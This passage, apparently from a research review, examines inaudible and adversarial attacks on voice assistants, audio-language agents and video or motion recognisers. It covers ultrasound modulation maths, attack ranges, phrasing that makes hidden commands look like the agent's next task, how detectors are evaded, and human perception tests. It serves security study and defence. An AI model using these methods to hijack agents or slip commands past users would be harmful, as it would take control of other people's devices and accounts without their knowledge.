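None of these studies demonstrates all four properties with a success rate useful to an attacker. The small perturbations from Torp and colleagues come closest, but their success rate against the unknown model was low, and an SNR of 28 dB or more doesn't prove that people can't hear them. Liao and colleagues have the best evidence that listeners notice little, but their attack doesn't let the attacker choose the output.

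Apart from AudioJailbreak, every study that states a distance kept the microphone within half a metre of the loudspeaker. That could represent a phone beside a laptop, but not a smart speaker across a room. The tests also didn't include an unsuspecting person who might hear the sound and step in.

Other attacks come close to combining all four. The music from Xu and colleagues, described earlier, carried chosen commands to commercial assistants through a loudspeaker, but people could hear it. Kamel and colleagues describe PhyTalker, which changes individual speech sounds during live playback. They report that it passed as a chosen speaker 85% of the time over the air, without access to the target model's weights. Wang and colleagues describe another attack, UTIO, as imperceptible, targeted and effective over the air, but it is unclear from their description whether it works on an unknown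 model.

No study in the table repeats another team's playback test with the same sounds and equipment, and the survey by Kamel and colleagues collects published results without rerunning the attacks. Jin and colleagues came closest to a replication when they rebuilt three earlier attacks to compare with AudioShield. One of these, AdvDDoS, had already worked over the air in its original study. In their test at 50 cm, it spoiled five of ten clips on Google Assistant and two of ten on each of Alexa and Siri. Part of the effect therefore seems to carry over to another laboratory, but the comparison used few clips, and the team had designed a competing method.

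## Ultrasound tests that exploit the microphone

In a basic ultrasound attack, the attacker plays a sound too high for people to hear, the microphone's hardware turns part of it into a spoken command, and the recogniser transcribes that command correctly. With an adversarial example, people and the machine receive the same sound, but the model misreads it. Adversarial training offers little protection against the basic ultrasound attack, because the command reaches the model as fairly clear speech. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights either, so researchers could try these attacks on finished products from the start.

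### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Before a phone converts sound into samples, the signal passes through a thin membrane that moves with the air pressure, an amplifier, and a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz. The filter would keep ultrasound out if the membrane and amplifier were perfectly linear, because a linear component adds no new frequencies. Real components are not quite linear, and strong ultrasound brings this out. As Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, a squared term describes the effect well enough:

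output = a · s + b · s²

Here s is the incoming sound, a is the normal gain and b is a much smaller number. Suppose the attacker wants the device to record a speech signal x. They use amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio, in which the strength of a steady high tone (the carrier) rises and falls with x:

s = (1 + m · x) · cos(2πft)

The carrier has frequency f, and m sets how strongly x changes it. All the frequencies in s lie close to f, so people can't hear them. Squaring a cosine gives one half plus half a cosine at twice the frequency, so the squared term becomes

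b · s² = (b/2) · (1 + m · x)² · (1 + cos(4πft))

The low-pass filter removes everything near f and 2f, which leaves

recorded signal = b · (½ + m · x + ½ · m² · x²)

The ½ is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The term m · x is the attacker's speech, and the last term is distortion. The filter can't remove the speech, because the hardware creates it before the signal reaches the filter, at the same frequencies as a real voice.

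If x is a 400 Hz tone, m = 0.5 and the carrier is at 40 kHz, the air carries only 39.6, 40 and 40.4 kHz. In the recording, m · x gives a 400 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.5, and the distortion term gives an 800 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.0625 (both in units of b). The unwanted tone has an eighth of the amplitude of the wanted one, so it is 18 dB lower. Speech contains many frequencies and produces a more complicated mixture, but Roy and colleagues found that the distortion stays weak enough to leave the command mostly intact.

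The squared term also makes the attack sensitive to distance. Halving the amplitude of the arriving ultrasound reduces the amplitude of the recovered speech to a quarter. If we ignore echoes and absorption, moving a small source from half a metre to four metres away weakens an audible voice by 18 dB and the speech recovered from an ultrasonic command by 36 dB. Air also absorbs ultrasound more strongly than audible sound, so the real loss is greater.

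### From DolphinAttack to longer distances

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, first tested two common types of microphone on their own. They played a 2 kHz tone modulated onto a 20 kHz carrier, and a 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both. They then attacked seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 products. Inaudible commands made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. Each kind of attack worked on at least one recogniser, though not necessarily on every product. The commands did not change the recognisers themselves, although a phone stays in airplane mode until somebody turns that mode off.

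An attacker also has to wake the assistant. Alexa accepted its wake word from anyone, but Siri responded only to the voice of the person who had trained it. Roy and colleagues assume that an attacker can synthesise the owner's voice, in which case Siri's voice check would slow the attacker down but not rule out the attack.

The attacks worked over short distances. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, puts DolphinAttack's maximum range at about 175 cm. A parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reported 100% success against an Android phone at three metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at two. A later paper by Roy and colleagues, which has the same main title, describes a parallel attack, apparently the one in the 2017 study, that reached ten feet (three metres) only by becoming partly audible.

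The loudspeaker limits the attack's range. Like the microphone, it contains a membrane and an amplifier, and its own squared term turns the ultrasound into audible speech before the sound leaves the device. This leakage is too faint to notice at low power, but reaching a more distant microphone takes more power, which makes the secret command audible.

Roy and colleagues reduced the leakage by dividing the signal among many loudspeakers, so that none of them played all the parts needed to recreate the command. In the derivation, squaring the carrier alone gives only a constant, and squaring the modulated part alone gives x², which is garbled. The intelligible term m · x comes from multiplying the two together, which happens only inside the microphone. With 61 small loudspeakers, the team controlled an Amazon Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (7.6 metres), a range limited by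 the power of their amplifier. The attack worked from outside a house only when the windows were open. Roy and colleagues left open whether more power would get the signal through glass, and whether it would start to produce audible sound inside people's ears.

Later attacks worked from farther away. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) report in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* that a follow-up to DolphinAttack used 40 loudspeakers and an external power supply to reach one iPhone model from 19.8 metres, but another from only 10. Their own attack, MetaAttack, uses a device small enough to carry in a bag. Averaged over five current assistants, it succeeded 76% of the time at 8.85 metres.

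### Ordinary loudspeakers

All these attacks need special equipment near the victim. NUIT (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removed that requirement by lowering the command to near-ultrasound, the highest frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers can produce. The victim's loudspeaker can then play the command into the victim's own microphone, so the attacker can be anywhere. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) reports a success rate of more than 80% for NUIT at 3.8 metres.

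People are more likely to hear near-ultrasound than ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues avoided the band from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. Ordinary loudspeakers also reproduce these frequencies weakly and unevenly. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their output is much weaker above 17 kHz, and that absorption and echoes distort the signal further on its way to the microphone.

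The phone's position matters more for ultrasound than for audible sound because the waves are much shorter. A 1 kHz tone has a wavelength of about 34 cm, so moving a phone by 3 cm hardly changes its place in the wave. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, and the same movement takes the phone past two whole waves. A short command may survive the resulting changes in the recording. Ling and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are unreliable for the long, structured instructions that a language model can follow, because they do not correct for these distortions. Ling and colleagues therefore measure the combined effect of the air and the microphone on different devices and in different surroundings, and adjust the sound in advance.

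The processing that the sound must survive also depends on the product. In some systems that Ling and colleagues describe, a separate recogniser still transcribes the speech first, so the recovered speech only has to be clear enough for that recogniser. The language model then receives ordinary text, with no sign that the words arrived as ultrasound. A successful attack on such a product is evidence about the microphone and the recogniser, but it is little evidence of how an audio-language model would treat the same recording.

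### When the user is speaking

DolphinAttack assumes that the device is idle. If somebody is talking to it, their voice and the recovered command reach the recogniser together. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, tested this with four phones half a metre from the source and sent the recordings to Microsoft's Azure transcription service. When the ultrasonic commands were played alone, Azure got 10.8% of their characters wrong. When a recorded request played at the same time, the error rate rose to 96%, even though the team had made the ultrasound more powerful.

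VRIFLE, an attack by Li and colleagues, uses ultrasound to deliver an adversarial perturbation. They compute the sound that the microphone recovers so that the recogniser writes "open the door" whatever the user says, and this sound isn't itself a spoken command. Since people can't hear the ultrasound, the attacker doesn't have to keep the perturbation faint and can search among much larger changes. A 1.2-second sound changes the command, and a further five-second sound makes the recogniser ignore the rest of what the user says, including any attempt to correct the mistake.

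However, the attacker again needs full access to the recogniser. Li and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2, an openly available model, and used the phones only to record. In simulations on 29,150 recordings not used to design the sounds, the first sound produced the chosen command in 18,946 cases (65%), and the muting sound produced an empty transcript in 27,531 (94%). In a separate test on 7,200 recordings, the two sounds together succeeded at least 92.8% of the time for each of ten target commands.

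To make the sounds work in a room, the team had to predict what the ultrasonic path would do to them. The room impulse responses described in the previous section are no help, because they assume a linear system and this attack depends on a nonlinear one. Li and colleagues instead measured how strongly each phone recovers different speech frequencies from ultrasound, and recorded the noise that the carrier itself causes. They then compared four kinds of signal at a distance of four metres, with a loudspeaker playing the user's speech:

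| What the ultrasound carried | Successes |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken command | 0 of 120 |
| Perturbation designed without a model of the path | 0 of 120 |
| Perturbation designed with a simple low-pass filter as the model | 26 of 120 |
| Perturbation designed with the full model | 120 of 120 |

The 120 trials in each group came from 40 recorded requests, each played three times, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is far too large for chance to explain. The difference also shows how much the attack depends on preparation for a particular phone. Sounds prepared for one Xiaomi phone worked 94.2% of the time on a Google Pixel but only 31.7% of the time on an iPhone 14 Pro.

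With the right preparation, VRIFLE succeeded in every trial up to nine metres and in 88.7% of trials at ten. The recovered sound had to be at least as loud as the user's voice. Success was just over 55% when the two were equally loud, and averaged 95.5% when the recovered sound was 5 dB louder. Li and colleagues had also considered driving the microphone with a modulated laser, which works from 100 metres away, but rejected it because the beam needs exact aim and leaves a visible spot.

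The longest distances in these studies are hard to compare, because each team chose its own stopping point:

| Attack | Source of the sound | Distance | Success at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Android phone | Ultrasonic equipment | 3 m | 100% |
| Roy and colleagues | 61 ultrasonic loudspeakers | 7.6 m | 50% |
| DolphinAttack follow-up, one iPhone model | 40 ultrasonic loudspeakers | 19.8 m | 100% |
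| NUIT | Ordinary loudspeaker | 3.8 m | Over 80% |
| MetaAttack | Portable device | 8.85 m | 76% |
| VRIFLE | Laboratory transmitter | 10 m | 88.7% |
| VRIFLE | Portable device | 1.8 m | 78% |
| VRIFLE | Ordinary loudspeaker | About 0.2 m | 11% of characters wrong |

The rates for Roy and colleagues, the DolphinAttack follow-up and NUIT are the ones the MetaGuardian study quotes. Li and colleagues obtained the VRIFLE figures by passing recordings to a recogniser they knew completely, whereas the other attacks had to make a finished assistant respond. However, only VRIFLE had to overcome somebody else's speech. Its range with an ordinary loudspeaker was about the length of a hand, which suggests that ultrasound from household equipment is a much smaller threat to a device in use than the ten-metre figure implies. That test used a 25.2 kHz carrier, well above NUIT's near-ultrasound, so it doesn't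 show how far NUIT would reach while somebody is speaking.

Higher power won't extend these ranges indefinitely. Li and colleagues point out that air is also slightly nonlinear, so a strong enough ultrasonic beam becomes audible on its way to the target, no matter which loudspeaker produces it.

### Ultrasound against voice agents

In their July 2026 study, Liu and colleagues also played hidden commands while a user was speaking, but they targeted models that take sound directly and can operate other software. They tested ten ways of disguising commands on 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-audio. They mixed the disguised commands into recordings of ordinary requests and gave each model imitation tools, such as a bank account and a home alarm. A trial succeeded if the model's replies and tool calls followed the attacker's command instead of the user's. Another language model helped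 judge the results.

The average success rate across all models and methods was 49%. The method modelled on DolphinAttack had the highest average of the ten, at 82%, and its success rate ranged from 64.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 92% on Gemini 3 Pro. A command disguised as a whisper succeeded 6% of the time.

We can learn little about ultrasound from the 82%, because the test used no ultrasound or microphone, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they simulated the microphone's contribution. Audio files at the sampling rates usual for speech models can't contain tones above 20 kHz. If the files contained the speech that a microphone would have recovered, the models received a fairly clear second voice, and the test measured which of the two voices they followed. That would explain why this method did best, since the others deliberately made the command harder to understand.

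The wording of the hidden commands also affected their success. Liu and colleagues began each command with a phrase to make it look like the model's next task. Commands that opened with a statement that the previous task was complete succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 20% for those that opened with an imitation of the model's own reasoning. Such phrases would not help an attack on an older assistant, which matches commands to a fixed list of actions.

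The attack usually kept the models from carrying out the user's own request. They completed 76% of ordinary requests correctly without interference and 12% with the simulated ultrasound. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has a reason to look at the screen, even if the command was inaudible. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the hardest model to hijack, completed only 42% of requests without an attack, so its resistance probably came partly from being bad at following spoken instructions in general.

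### Tests in a room and on a commercial phone

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through the air from half a metre away. They moved the source around the device in steps of 15 degrees and repeated each combination 20 times. Mean success fell from 69% when the source pointed straight at the device to 28% at 90 degrees, where some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time. These means cover all ten methods, most of them audible, so they don't show how ultrasound alone behaves. At 2.5 metres, VRIFLE succeeded every time between 15 and 150 degrees as long as the beam still covered the phone's lower microphone, which suggests that the angle itself need not matter much.

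Distance weakened the inaudible methods more than the audible ones, as the squared term predicts. Foreign-language commands, which need no ultrasound, still worked in 10 of 12 single cases at distances of two to five metres.

The most realistic test used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. Twenty volunteers each asked it to check the weather and plan a route, while the researchers injected a different command. The inaudible attacks succeeded in about 60% of roughly 200 interactions. The sound came from a laboratory signal generator, a power amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, so the result shows that the phone was vulnerable but not that an attacker could easily attack it in public. In a separate demonstration, an ultrasonic command made the phone share its live location and text the link to another phone. Liu and colleagues describe the office where this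 happened as noisy in one part of the paper and quiet in another, so it is hard to know how demanding the conditions were.

The two teams measured success differently, which may explain why Liu and colleagues reached 60% when Li and colleagues found that plain ultrasonic commands never worked while somebody was speaking. Li and colleagues required an exact transcript from a recogniser that transcribes a single stream of words, and overlapping voices easily spoil that. Liu and colleagues only required the agent to act on the hidden command. An audio-language model may manage that after picking up a few important words, especially when the command is phrased as a new task. This explanation is untested, because neither team applied the other's measure to its own recordings. If it is right, newer systems are more exposed to plain ultrasound than the recognisers they replace.

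### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

An extra filter helps only if it blocks the ultrasonic signal before it reaches the parts that create the audible copy. The MetaGuardian study by Ning and colleagues explains that manufacturers can't easily add such a filter to existing products because the membrane and amplifier usually sit together inside a sealed chip, and an external electronic filter would need its own sensor and power supply. Roy and colleagues point out that a second microphone, sensitive to ultrasound, could detect the carrier directly. This would be simple to add to new devices but wouldn't help people who already own a device without one.

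MetaGuardian is a small 3D-printed cover that blocks the sound mechanically. Its tiny cavities resonate at ultrasonic frequencies and absorb the sound's energy, which makes it an acoustic metamaterial (a material whose shape gives it unusual effects on sound). In simulations, less than 15% of the sound between 16 and 40 kHz got through. If that figure refers to sound pressure, the recovered command would fall to about 2% of its former amplitude, a loss of 33 dB, because the squared term also squares the reduction.

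Ning and colleagues tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers against their own reconstructions of NUIT, DolphinAttack and the long-range attack by Roy and colleagues. The cover stopped every attempt at the longest distances reported for these attacks, and more than 93% at half a metre. Each rate comes from 30 attempts, so even where the cover stopped them all, its true failure rate could be up to about 10%. The success rates for unprotected devices appear to come from the original studies. The attack by Roy and colleagues already failed half the time at 7.6 metres, so the cover accounts for only part of the failures at that distance.

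The devices still recognised every ordinary command in a test of three commands spoken by 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice. But the cover also blocks ultrasound that some devices need to detect nearby objects or recognise gestures. Ning and colleagues ran most of their tests in a quiet laboratory and warn that performance may differ elsewhere.

### Detecting the traces

Software can look for the distortion term, ½ · m² · x². The square of a speech signal is never negative, so its average rises and falls with the loudness of the speech, a few times a second. This puts energy below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost none. Roy and colleagues built a detector that looks for energy in this band, checks whether it matches the speech at higher frequencies, and measures whether the waveform is lopsided. An attacker who adds another signal to cancel the distortion either damages the command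 or raises the noise in the same band, which is also suspicious. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

Two other teams rebuilt this detector and got much worse results. Li and colleagues found that it classified only 45% of VRIFLE recordings correctly, partly because a computed perturbation lacks the regular structure of a voice. When they designed the sounds to resemble normal speech in the features the detector measures, its accuracy fell to 31%. Ning and colleagues recorded the same command on different phones and found that one of the three features varied by 81% between phones. On three of the five phones, the detector mistook the attack for a real command. Both teams were promoting competing systems, but they found different weaknesses, and each weakness follows from how the detector works. The original 98% is therefore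 a fair estimate only for plain spoken commands on microphones like those Roy and colleagues used.

Other detectors compare when a sound reaches each of several microphones on the same device. Ning and colleagues note that only the manufacturers could install detection software on smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei, because these companies don't give outside developers access to the raw sound.

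### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues proposed a defence for agents that doesn't depend on how the hidden command arrived. Their software splits the recording into two tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the quieter track. It blocks the request if that track is loud enough, seems to come from a different speaker and contains a meaningful instruction. It doesn't need a sample of the user's voice beforehand.

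This cut the success rate of the simulated ultrasound from 82% to 34%, and that of a related high-frequency method from 71% to 2%. Instructions telling the model to ignore injected commands helped less, because the model processes them only after the two voices have been mixed. An attacker could also defeat the voice comparison by replaying or cloning the user's voice, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

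The larger problem is that the defence often blocks harmless requests when other people are talking nearby. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of recorded background noise. The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of them at a station, in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, where several people were talking at once. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm a request instead of blocking it, but in a meeting like the one they tested, it would have to ask about a third of the time when the request was harmless.

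## Tests of whether people notice

Whether an attack is imperceptible depends on who is listening or watching, what equipment they use and what task they are doing, so researchers can check it only by testing people. AudioHijack and several other strong attacks described so far were presented without such a test.

### Four kinds of test

| Design | What participants do | What it can show | What it can miss |
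|---|---|---|---|
| Same-or-different comparison | Compare a clip with the original | Whether attentive people can find any difference | Small differences, if there are few trials |
| Spotting the altered clip | Pick out the clips they think somebody altered from a mixed batch | Whether altered clips stand out among ordinary ones | Oddities that people notice but take for normal faults |
| Quality rating | Score how clean or natural each version seems | Whether one method does less damage than another | Differences that people notice but don't mind |
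| Use without warning | Do an ordinary task while researchers inject the signal | Whether busy people react | Signals that would be obvious to somebody listening for them |

The comparison test is the hardest for an attack to pass, because participants have the original, which the victim of a real attack rarely does. If people can't find a difference even with the original, they are unlikely to notice one while busy with something else. Testing people without warning is closest to real life but hard to repeat with the same people, because they start listening for strange sounds once a researcher has asked whether they heard one.

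Researchers often conclude that people can't hear a perturbation because listeners' answers did not differ significantly from guessing. This is weak evidence when the test is small. Suppose one listener chooses between two options ten times. Guessing gives five right answers on average, and the listener needs at least nine for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A listener who hears enough to be right 70% of the time in the long run would get nine or ten right in only about 15% of such tests.

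Accuracy also understates how often people hear something. If listeners hear the difference in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

d + (1 − d)/2

An accuracy of 59% therefore means that they heard the difference in 18% of trials.

### Masking and the hearing threshold

The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a person can detect a sound, and it varies with frequency. A louder sound raises the threshold for sounds close to it, an effect called masking. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the thresholds that MP3 compression uses to select what to discard. The attack puts its perturbation where the recording makes it hardest to hear.

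The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor substitute for a listening test because it doesn't account for masking. Suppose a recording contains a steady 1 kHz tone at 60 dB, and an attacker adds a second tone at 30 dB. The SNR is 30 dB whatever the pitch of the second tone. The first tone would hide a second tone at 1.1 kHz, but most people would clearly hear one at 5 kHz in a quiet room.

Masking calculations also have limits. Their thresholds describe a typical listener, and some people hear better. The thresholds also depend on how loud the sound is when it reaches the ear, which the file alone does not determine. Schönherr and colleagues therefore assumed that the strongest part of every recording was 95 dB. If part of a perturbation is calculated to be 5 dB below the threshold of hearing in silence, and a user plays the file 10 dB louder than assumed, that part will be 5 dB above the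 threshold.

Schönherr and colleagues therefore also played people their recordings, which contained hidden commands for Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser. In the first part of the test, listeners wrote down what they heard. None of them made out a hidden command, and they understood the original speech as well as before. But they could have heard a hiss or crackle and still written down the right words.

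The second part was a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate the quality of several versions of a clip side by side, usually including an unmarked copy of the original and a deliberately poor version. The masking calculation greatly improved the scores. This is good evidence that masking hides a perturbation better than a simple limit on its size, but a clip with an improved score can still sound altered. The researchers describe the changes as "barely distinguishable" from the original, a weaker claim than inaudibility. Qin and colleagues also checked their masked perturbations with a human study in 2019.

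### Scores in place of listeners

Chen and colleagues relied on calculated scores for AudioHijack, which disguises its changes as room echo. They altered 15 clips of speech, everyday sounds and music, and compared their method with two that add a perturbation directly:

| Method | SNR, speech | SNR, sounds | SNR, music | Speech quality (PESQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, with a cap on each sample | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB | 1.18 |
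| Added, with a penalty on total size | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB | 2.23 |
| AudioHijack | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB | 3.16 |

For the AudioHijack figures, Chen and colleagues added ordinary echo to the original clip and measured how far the altered clip differed from that version. They consider this the fair comparison because the method is meant to sound like natural echo, but it leaves the echo itself out of the measurement. If the echo had a tenth of the power of the speech, the SNR measured against the original would be about 10 dB instead of 29 dB.

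The lower figure would be misleading too, because people hear echo in most rooms and rarely find it odd. Neither figure shows how a particular listener would react. A user who has never heard the original podcast may accept the altered one without question, while the person who recorded it might wonder where the echo came from.

The other scores don't settle whether people would notice the attack either. PESQ, a formula developed for telephone networks, predicts how listeners would rate speech. Its scale ends at about 4.5, so 3.16 leaves plenty of room for audible differences. Chen and colleagues also report 0.92 out of 1 on a measure of intelligibility, which concerns whether people could follow the words. The measures also give conflicting rankings of which clips hide the attack best. Everyday sounds had the lowest SNR of the three kinds of clip, which suggests the most distortion, but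 also the smallest difference in spectral shape, which suggests the least. Chen and colleagues attribute the second result to the many silences in those clips.

The AudioHijack study involved no human listeners, so its claim that users would not notice the changes is still a prediction. The changes may well be hard to notice, since AudioHijack scores better than the alternatives and its spectrograms look much cleaner.

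In *On the Human Evaluation of Universal Audio Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Jon Vadillo and Roberto Santana asked people to evaluate recordings altered with universal perturbations, which are single sounds designed to work on many recordings. They concluded that the usual distortion measures do not reliably reflect what listeners perceive.

### Listening tests with ultrasound

Ling and colleagues carried out a strict comparison test of commands at 17 to 22 kHz, a band that is partly audible. Thirty-two people aged 21 to 63 sat about a metre from a loudspeaker playing at about 70 dB. They heard a background recording on its own and the same recording with a hidden command, each with a label. They then heard an unlabelled clip and had to say which of the two it matched. The researchers repeated this with five backgrounds:

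| Background | Correct answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 52.1% | 0.614 |
| Office | 47.5% | 0.516 |
| Restaurant | 48.3% | 0.718 |
| Park | 52.5% | 0.516 |
| Street | 49.2% | 0.829 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from 50% if everyone was guessing, so none of these results suggests that people heard the command. Participants also rated the difference between the two labelled clips on a scale where 5 meant they could not tell them apart. The average rating was at least 4.92 for every background.

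The p-values match 192 trials for each background, or six per person. For the quiet background, where a faint sound is easiest to hear, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 45% and 59%. At 59%, people would have heard the command in 18% of trials. Combining all five backgrounds gives 960 trials and a range of about 47% to 53%, so people would have heard the command in at most about 6% of trials. The combined result is much better evidence than any of the five alone, though it treats repeated answers from the same person as independent.

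An average can also hide a few people with unusually good hearing. If four of the 32 participants had heard the command every time and the others had guessed, about 108 of the 192 answers for the quiet background would have been right. About 100 were, which is well within the range of chance. The combined results for all five backgrounds are consistent with only one or two such people. Ling and colleagues report results only for the whole group and don't describe a hearing test, so readers can't tell whether the youngest participants did better than the oldest.

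Liu and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. In their test on the Doubao phone, neither the 20 volunteers nor the people running the session knew when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer completed ten trials with each of three kinds of disguise, which gave 600 judgements. Liu and colleagues measured awareness (whether people noticed an odd sound) separately from comprehension (whether they understood the command):

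- **Ultrasound.** Both awareness and comprehension were low.
- **Distorted sounds, such as pulses.** Awareness was high, because sudden noises attract attention.
- **Dialects, foreign languages and fast speech.** People often noticed a voice but did not understand it.

Separating the two measures matters because they call for different defences. People who notice a strange voice can check the screen or cancel the request, even if they don't understand a word, but they have no reason to do so if they hear nothing.

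The volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and had all passed a hearing test. Each made the same request 30 times, so they probably came to expect strange sounds after the first few. This may have made them more alert than an ordinary user. If so, their low awareness of ultrasound is even more convincing.

However, 600 judgements from 20 people are much weaker evidence about the public than one judgement from each of 600 people. If one person in ten could hear the ultrasonic attack, a random group of 20 would still have about a 12% chance of including none of them, however many trials each person completed. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and describe the test as a focused study rather than a survey of the population.

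### Whether people see altered movement

A small change is harder to hide in a moving skeleton than in a photograph, because a frame of skeleton data has few numbers to alter and viewers quickly notice a single misplaced joint. Tiny errors in position can also produce large errors in acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a joint that alternates between one millimetre left and one millimetre right of its true position would appear to tremble, accelerating at 3.6 metres per second squared, over a third of the acceleration of gravity.

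In *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021), Wang, He and colleagues therefore designed an attack called SMART that limits changes in acceleration and bone length as well as position. They showed short animations to 41 people aged 18 to 37 in three tests.

In the first test, participants saw an altered movement and chose between its true label and the wrong one the recogniser had given. They chose the true label 93% of the time, so the alteration had rarely changed what the action looked like. In the second, they compared pairs of altered movements and said which looked more natural. They preferred SMART to three simpler versions of the attack, including one that limited only how far the joints moved, even though SMART generally moved the joints further than that version did. The size of a change is therefore an even less reliable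 guide to what people notice in motion than in sound.

In the third test, participants compared two movements side by side. They knew that the one on the left was the original and had to say whether the one on the right had been altered. They saw no change in 82% of the altered movements. Most participants were almost always right about unaltered pairs, so they probably spotted the other 18% by seeing a difference rather than by guessing.

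The 82% figure may still make the attack seem harder to notice than it is. To screen out careless participants, Wang and colleagues excluded anyone who judged fewer than 80% of the unaltered pairs correctly. Someone who always answered "no change" would pass that check and would also appear to miss every attack. A forced choice like the one Ling and colleagues used avoids this problem, because someone who always gives the same answer is right only about half the time.

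The visibility of the changes also depended on which recogniser was attacked. In a further comparison, participants saw no difference in 90% of movements altered to fool a recogniser called ST-GCN, but in only 42% of those altered to fool another, HRNN. The attack fooled both recognisers almost every time, so its success rate did not indicate that people could see most of the changes made to fool HRNN.

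In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks visibly degrade movement and that poor data has hidden the damage. Many skeleton datasets already contain jitter from the cameras that tracked the joints, so a little more does not stand out. Wang and colleagues had seen the same problem and left the noisiest of their three datasets out of their viewing tests.

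To measure how much each attack distorts movement, Chang and colleagues calculated how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes, reasoning that muscles produce smooth movement. Lower scores mean smoother movement. On a clean motion-capture collection, SMART scored 111 and their own attack scored 16. On a noisy collection, the scores were nearly equal, at 404 and 396, as their argument predicts.

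They also mixed altered and unaltered movements of the same type and asked volunteers, with no time limit, to pick the ones they thought had been altered. Volunteers found the new attack the hardest to spot. A person checking a system's input would face a similar task, seeing many movements with no originals for comparison.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older attacks. Chang and colleagues tried them on newer recognisers protected by randomized smoothing, a defence that SMART was not designed to overcome. The smoothness score is also a computed substitute for human judgement, and the team's own attack does well on it. But the argument about noisy data doesn't depend on which attack is better, and it casts doubt on any claim of invisibility based on jittery data.

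### Stronger attacks are easier to notice

When Chang and colleagues adapted SMART to the protected recogniser, its success rate rose from 43% to 81%, but its smoothness score worsened from 98 to 341. Attacks on sound show a similar trade-off. Xu and colleagues explain that attackers need large perturbations to get past commercial speech recognisers. They cite two earlier listening studies, in which only 10.78% of listeners thought recordings from an attack called Ni-Occam sounded normal, and 46% of participants could identify the commands hidden by KENKU. In tests by Liu and colleagues, pulses succeeded 76% of the time on audio files, more often than most other disguises, but were easy for people to notice.

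Attackers can partly avoid the trade-off by hiding the attack where people are less likely to notice it. Xu and colleagues used dense music. Liu and colleagues made a disguised command louder when people were less likely to understand it. Ultrasound avoids more of the trade-off than either method, until it is powerful enough to become audible.

Neither Ling and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested children or teenagers, who are the most likely to hear high-pitched attacks because the ability to hear high frequencies declines with age. The youngest participants were 21 and 20, respectively, but many homes with voice assistants include children or teenagers. This gap matters most for the commands Ling and colleagues tested, which start at 17 kHz. A child might clearly hear a sound that adults could not distinguish from background noise.

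## Experiments on video, gesture and body motion

Someone who wants a system to misread a movement can edit the recorded data, interfere with the camera or sensor (for example, with a flickering lamp), or have a person move differently. Nearly all the evidence comes from edited data, where researchers can change any single joint or pixel. Having a person move differently would require neither equipment nor access to the system, but the argument that this could work relies mostly on calculations.

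### Timing an attack on a live video stream

Video classifiers label short clips rather than single frames. C3D, for example, assigns one label to 16 consecutive frames, about half a second of video. At 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, a clip contains 602,112 numbers, so an attacker can make many small changes whose effects add up.

In a live stream, the attacker doesn't know where each clip begins, and the right change to a frame depends on its place in the clip. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations for the same videos with clips starting at different frames, then compared the changes to each frame. When the start moved by one frame, the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical patterns. An attack prepared for one starting point is therefore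 weaker at another.

Their solution is a 16-frame pattern that repeats throughout the stream and works wherever a clip begins. To find it, they

minimise λ · Σ −log[1 − Q(x + roll(p, o))] + Σ −log Q(x′ + roll(p, o))

Here p is the pattern, and roll(p, o) is the same pattern shifted by o frames, with the end wrapping round to the start. Q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The first sum, over clips x of the action the attacker wants to hide, lowers that probability. The second, over clips x′ of every other action, keeps it high, because an operator would soon notice if every action were misclassified. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

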